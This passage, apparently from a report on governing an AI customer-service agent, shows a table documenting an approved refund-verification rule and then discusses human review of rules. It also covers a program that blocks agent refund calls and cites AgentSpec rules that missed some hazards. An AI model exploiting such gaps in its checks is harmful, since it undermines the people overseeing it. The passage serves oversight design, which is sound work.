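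| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | No refund or voucher before a successful identity check of the person who placed the order |
| Evidence | No breach in 300 opportunities across 30 operators; two corrections by supervisors; one stated reason |
| Change made in review | A check by phone counts if the operator recorded it |
| Approved by | Head of customer service, with the date |
| Applied through | The agent's instructions, and a program that checks refund and voucher calls |
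| Next review | In six months, or when the shop adds a new way to pay customers |

The change made in review could not have been worked out from the logs. A later manager can use the name and date to find whom to ask, and the evidence to see what would justify dropping the rule. Reviewers should see only a few candidate rules at a time, each with cases it would have blocked, so that they don't start approving out of habit.

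Turning the approved sentence into code can introduce new errors. When OpenAI's o1 wrote AgentSpec rules for household robots, 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. The shop should therefore test both the written rule and the finished program on its planted violations. Approved rules can also serve as the limits in training like Tu and Tu's, so that the agent proposes fewer calls that the program has to block.
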